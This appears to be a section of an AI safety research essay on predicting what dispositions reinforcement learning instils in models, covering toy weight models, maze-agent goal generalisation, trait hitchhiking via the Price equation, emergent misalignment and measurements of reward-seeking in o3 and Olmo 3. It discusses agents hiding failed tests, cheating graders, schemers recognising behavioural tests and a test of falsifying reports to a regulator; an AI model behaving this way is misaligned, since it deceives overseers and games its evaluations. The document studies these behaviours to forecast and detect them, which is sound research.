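In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on what the model does. A basic method samples an action and changes the weights along the gradient of the action's log-probability, multiplied by the reward. A functional symmetry leaves the probability of every action unchanged, so each of these gradients is perpendicular to the symmetry direction. Their reward-weighted sum is therefore perpendicular too, whichever actions the model samples. So is the gradient of the common penalty on moving too far from the original model, because that penalty depends only on the outputs. The conservation laws of functional symmetries therefore still hold for small steps, but laws that depend on a fixed dataset may not.

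The conservation laws hold for any reward, so they can't tell us what the grader rewards. Suppose a coding agent can either report a failed test or hide it, and it reports the failure with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a·b)). The weights start at a = 2 and b = 1, so the agent initially reports 88% of failures. If the grader rewards reporting, training raises a·b. When a·b reaches 5, the weights are (2.59, 1.93) and the agent reports 99.3% of failures. If the grader rewards hiding, training lowers a·b. When a·b reaches −5, the weights are (2.59, −1.93) and the agent reports 0.7%. The conserved imbalance a² − b² is 3 throughout both runs.

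The imbalance can still limit what the agent learns from the reward. If a and b both start at √2, the agent again reports 88% of failures, but the imbalance is zero, so a·b can't become negative. Rewarding the agent for hiding failures then can't lower its reporting rate below 50%. A larger network could probably go lower by using other neurons.

Sampling adds another kind of path dependence. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a way to cheat the grader on each attempt, about 61% of runs with 500 attempts will never include it. In the other runs, the cheat is rewarded at least once, which makes it more likely to happen again. Two runs with identical starting weights and the same grader can therefore develop different dispositions, and you can't tell from their conserved quantities which run included the cheat.

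### A measurement that would close the gap

To forecast a disposition from the weights, a developer would need a measurement with three properties:

1. It has the same value for any two settings connected by a functional symmetry.
2. It differs between models that fit the training data equally well but behave differently in the situations that matter.
3. A known rule gives its change during training from the data, the rewards and the optimiser.

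In the two-weight model, 2·w1 − w2 has all three properties. A neuron's imbalance has the third under gradient flow but lacks the first, because rescaling the neuron changes it. The learning coefficient has the first, but it measures only complexity, so a schemer and an honest model could have the same value. A behavioural test also has the first, but it can lack the second if a schemer recognises the test, and there is no established rule for how its result will change with further training.

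*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by changing the data distribution, which shapes the model's internal structure and, through it, how the model generalises. It also warns that many distributions may favour simplistic and dangerous alternatives to human values. The account would have to connect particular internal structures to particular dispositions before a developer could use it to make forecasts.

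Others also think some version of the link is attainable. Hubinger hopes for tools that explain why each training step changes a model as it does, though he said in 2022 that the field first had to learn to understand finished models. Belrose and Pope think researchers can make progress by reducing questions about goals to questions about behaviour in the training data. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* is much more sceptical of confident forecasts of future systems' motives, whether optimistic or pessimistic, but also recommends studying the selection process directly.

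*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* proposes measuring how well a model halfway through training predicts the final model, and how well one finished run predicts another. Neither measurement requires a complete theory. If neither the halfway model nor another finished run predicts the disposition, a forecaster would need to find out what changed late in training and what differed between the runs.

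## Experiments that predict which disposition training produces

### Predicting a maze agent's goal from its training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests how well finished training runs of small game-playing agents predict new ones. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object has a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. After training, Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

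Training on a red cross doesn't determine what an agent should do when choosing between a black cross and a red ring, but the agents' choices were consistent. The researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and the scores predicted the object chosen more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept some of their preference for the first goal after training on the second.

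To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replace an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent variables inferred from its behaviour instead of read from the network. A matrix S, shared by all agents, turns the ten variables into a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and an agent alone in a maze with that object reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The method simulates training by gradient ascent on this probability plus a small bonus for randomness, which stops v from growing without limit. In the fitted model, v settles at about 1.43, where the agent reaches the object 81% of the time.

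Without a distractor, every simulated step moves the latent variables in the same direction, which depends only on the goal's features and S. Training therefore moves them in a straight line to the nearest point where the goal has its final value. This is a projection, as in the two-weight model, where training ends at the solution nearest to the start. For an agent with two goals, training performs two projections.

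For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero and training stops when the goal is worth 2:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, training on the first goal gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1, so training on the second goal only has to add another 1, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although it trained on crosses last. In the real agents, too, a feature shared by both goals became more valuable, the new feature in the second goal gained less than it would have on its own, and reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences.

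The matrix S accounts for some features being easier to learn than others. With the fitted values, training from zero on a red cross gives 67% of the goal's value to the cross shape, while training on a red diamond gives 44% to the diamond shape. In the experiment, the agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, and the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

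Brown and Young score each method by the distance between its predicted probabilities and the observed ones (the KL divergence), where zero is perfect:

| Method | Agents left out of the fitting | Two-goal agents, fitting only one-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Latent variables, ignoring the order of goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent variables, using the last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
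| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Even a model with one score per object, fitted to each agent's own choices, has an error of 0.092. The full method identifies the preferred object 87.7% of the time, but that figure comes from agents used in the fitting.

The forecast for a left-out agent needs only its list of goals and distractors and 57 constants fitted to other agents. A researcher could therefore make it before training the agent, but only after training many similar ones. The method clearly beats the sensible guess that only the last goal matters. Accounting for the order of goals improves the forecast only slightly. Brown and Young trained one agent per history, so the experiment doesn't show how much preferences vary between random seeds.

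The method doesn't use the network's symmetries, but the latent variables have a loss symmetry of their own. Moving them at right angles to the training direction doesn't change the simulated objective, so the corresponding combinations stay constant until the goal changes. In the second row of the first table, red minus cross is 1 before and after the second goal, and diamond stays at 1. The simulated agent retains information about its first goal through these conserved quantities. However, they are combinations of ten fitted numbers, and nobody has derived them from the agent's weights.

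### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues ask why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine.

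Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad solution, but a narrow one also exists. With an added penalty for changing its answers outside medicine, the model learned to give bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when noise was added to that change.

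The two-weight model shows how such a preference could arise. Let w1 respond to a feature that is present only in medical questions, and w2 to one that is present in all questions and twice as strong. A medical question is the input (1, 2), and we train the model to output a harmfulness of 5 for it. The purely narrow solution is (5, 0) and the purely broad one is (0, 2.5), which is half the size. If we add noise in proportion to each solution's size, the loss rises four times as much for the narrow one, so efficiency and stability measure the same advantage in this model. Gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). On a non-medical question, (0, 2), which was not in the training data, the output is 4, so 80% of the harmfulness carries over.

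Soligo, Turner and colleagues needed both trained solutions to make their comparison, so the comparison explains the outcome but doesn't predict it. Their explanation doesn't use symmetry, but symmetry affects how to measure a solution's size. The two matrices of a low-rank adapter can be rescaled against each other without changing their product, so a fair comparison has to use the size of the product.

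### The Price equation

In reinforcement learning, researchers can track how a disposition spreads through a model's outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. Here the population is the model's possible outputs, weighted by probability. Each output has a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.

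Suppose 20% of outputs have the trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.95. The trait's share becomes 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%, and the other outputs make up 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. In general,

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs],

where ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability, Cov is the covariance and E the average over the old model's outputs. The covariance is the average of ω·s minus the product of the two averages. In the example it is 0.24 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is the whole change.

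The last term covers changes in the score of a given output. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured from a model's internal activity, since an update may change that activity even when the text is the same.

Training can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't score it. Suppose half of 100 outputs are correct, and training on correctness multiplies the probability of correct outputs by 1.5 and of wrong ones by 0.5. If 14 of the correct outputs and 6 of the wrong ones are flattering, training multiplies the probability of flattering outputs by 1.2 on average and of the others by 0.95. These match the numbers above, although the reward doesn't depend on flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

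The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. But calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change only after it happens. Assuming that ω will stay the same doesn't make the equation predictive. In the example, the first update triples the odds of a correct answer. If the next one does too, the share of flattering outputs rises to 26.4%, not to the 28.8% that another factor of 1.2 would give, because most outputs are already correct and further selection has less effect. The share can't pass 28% however long this training continues, because that is the proportion of correct outputs that are flattering.

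Soubki and colleagues say this and add that a forecast would need a "closure", an extra rule that links the quantities at one step to those at the next.

### Sycophancy and internal features

Soubki and colleagues tested the accounting on two small language models. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint on each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right and ran 100 updates with three random seeds for each setting. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when it suggested a different wrong one.

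Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Training with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, had almost no effect by the end on how often models followed wrong hints. The change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every setting, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the wrong hint.

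A simpler rule, based only on the training data, could have predicted the direction. With four options, as in the researchers' example question, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right 50% of the time is worth following.

In the second test, they trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school arithmetic problems and tracked 15 internal features. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate signals. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so that the last term of the equation stayed at zero. Over 20 updates, the calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

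In this test, a feature's correlation with reward before training predicted the direction in which its activity would change, but not the size of the change. The researchers picked five features because their activity initially correlated positively with reward, and five because it correlated negatively. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, until they levelled off after about three to five updates. Five control features with no initial correlation mostly stayed near their starting levels. Symmetry had no role in either test.

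### Forecasts from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supplies a rule of the kind that the Price equation lacks. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, its developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then scored a few dozen groups of outputs, each group answering the same prompt. They measured how common a behaviour was, π, and its selective advantage, g, which is how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives in standard deviations within a group. They predict that the log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), will change at the rate

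dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π·(1 − π).

The developers take the learning constant κη from one completed run and reuse it for others. A behaviour becomes more common when g is positive, becomes less common when g is negative, and stays about as common when g is near zero. The factor π·(1 − π) appears because training can favour a behaviour only by comparing outputs that have it with outputs that don't.

This factor makes rare behaviours slow to spread. If the advantage is constant, the equation implies that a behaviour starting in 1% of outputs takes about 17 times as long to reach half of them as one starting in 20%. A behaviour starting in 0.1% takes about 155 times as long as one starting in 20%. The research group Geodesic calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, and argues for studying the alignment of models just before heavy reinforcement learning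 begins.

The same reasoning, applied to the reward itself, implies that reward rises in proportion to how much it varies within a group. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the different parts of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for the baseline predictor, the share of tasks that the starting model could solve in at least one of several attempts. Reflection AI also used the equation for L to forecast whether misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different reward functions. The developers then changed the reward and filtered the data to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

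This study comes closer than the others to the standard in the first section. Its forecast uses measurements taken before reinforcement learning, carries over to runs not used to fit the constant, and beats a reasonable baseline. However, the 318-run comparison concerns reward, and a grader could already detect the misbehaviours.

The measurements π and g are partly suited to forecasting dispositions. They depend only on outputs, so functional symmetries don't change them, and the equation approximately describes how π changes. But they can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model if the two behave alike on the training prompts. If a behaviour never occurs on those prompts, its advantage can't be measured, and the equation keeps its π at zero.

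The weights don't appear in the equation, so the fitted constant would have to absorb any effect of the imbalance between layers on learning speed. Two models can give the same outputs and still learn at different speeds, as happened with the diagonal network. Reflection AI describes something similar in a large model. Rewriting the reasoning examples used in fine-tuning left the model's initial conversation score unchanged, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. The developers did not compare conserved quantities, so the cause could instead be a difference in how varied the answers were.

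Forecasts can also start from the training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels study Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. One stage of its training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They measured how the model's internal activity differs between the two answers in a pair, and used dot products to compare these differences with the model's internal representations of various values. Without any training, this comparison predicted how the model's values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Safety-related values, for example, had become stronger during the earlier fine-tuning on demonstrations but weakened during this stage.

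The method resembles a forecast from the tangent kernel. It needs the model's internal activity at the start but not its symmetries.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reward-seeking is harder to forecast this way because it is a reason for behaviour, and different reasons can produce the same output. The behavioural selection model treats these reasons as what training selects. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the model's central definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Its final influence also depends on its prior, which is how likely the pattern was before selection began.

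When several motivations lead to the same behaviour, the prior determines which one the model learns. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training would favour about equally, so even strong selection for high scores wouldn't single it out. A model with aligned motivations might also score close to the maximum with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for behaviour the developer would otherwise not want.

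*Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into a toy mathematical model. It hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about reward is useful in every environment, while a local habit is useful in only one. Even if reward-seeking starts out rarer, it can still dominate with enough extra diversity. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly straight on a plot with logarithmic scales.

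A rough calculation with Reflection AI's equation shows why. Suppose a local habit starts in 1% of outputs in each environment, reward-seeking starts in 0.01% everywhere, and both have the same advantage. If a fixed amount of training is split equally among N environments, each local habit receives only 1/N of it. Reward-seeking benefits from all of it, provided that what the model learns in one environment transfers to the rest. If each habit's growth is calculated independently, reward-seeking reaches half of the outputs first when there are more than about 93 environments. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, the threshold is about 925, so each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires about ten times as many environments.

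The result depends heavily on reward-seeking carrying over between tasks. If learning to seek reward in a coding task doesn't make the model more likely to seek it in a writing task, diversity slows reward-seeking as much as it slows the habits. A comment on *Physics of RL* also raises this condition, and says the toy model adds "learnability", the idea that some motivations become dominant because the reward they earn improves faster. For instance, a model that reasons about reward might find effective strategies sooner even if it starts out worse.

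*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

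In principle, a developer can use these models to make forecasts before training. To apply them to reward-seeking in a particular language model, the developer would first have to measure how common reward-seeking reasoning is at the start and how well it carries over between tasks. Neither the toy model nor the behavioural selection model uses the symmetries of the network, but architecture could still affect their predictions through the prior and through how strongly one task affects another.

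### Measuring reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

A forecast of reward-seeking is useful only if someone can check it. Højmark and colleagues do this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while the developer prefers its opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks and calculate

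grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the developer wants f.

If the copies use the feature 90% and 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with the developer would have a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because a model that has only learned that its grader likes the feature might assume that its users like it too, and use it to please them.

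The team applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities without safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, both in the broken-promise test from the first section and in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

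Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose disposition they already knew. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training the model to cheat graders raised the average gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly changed far less. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please.

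These checks are good evidence that the gap reflects whom a model tries to please. They leave some doubt about the trend in o3, because later checkpoints might absorb the invented documents more fully. Stronger beliefs would widen the grader gap even if the model's slight preference for the grader stayed constant. The gap between two authorities it treats equally would still stay near zero, so the flat comparisons alone can't rule out this explanation.

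The study measures a disposition that training has already produced. Its only predictor is the amount of reinforcement learning, and the researchers expect reward-seeking to grow as laboratories do more of it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post from 4 December 2026, reports that the effect did not appear when the method was applied to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

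The negative result for Olmo 3 shows that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model. It doesn't overturn the finding for o3, since the two models differ in size, data and training. The selection models suggest comparing how varied the two sets of training tasks were and how often each model reasoned about its grader at the start. Olmo 3 is easier to study because its training is public.

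### The experiment with a conserved quantity

These studies predict dispositions from training histories, rewards, outputs or internal activity. None of them changes a conserved quantity and then measures a disposition, so they don't show whether the starting imbalance between a network's layers affects what it learns to pursue.

Testing this on the maze agents would take little compute. Their networks use ReLU, so a researcher could multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing how the untrained agent behaves. Several copies rescaled this way would start with the same behaviour but very different imbalances. The researcher would train each copy on a red cross, using plain gradient steps small enough to approximately preserve the imbalances, and then have it choose between black crosses and red rings. If the layer scale changes which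 features the network learns first, the copies should differ in how strongly they prefer shape over colour.

The researcher would need several random seeds for each imbalance, because chance alone can change a disposition. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on rewards that it gave itself. The runs began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Yet some of the models claimed to have human-like feelings, one professed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words.
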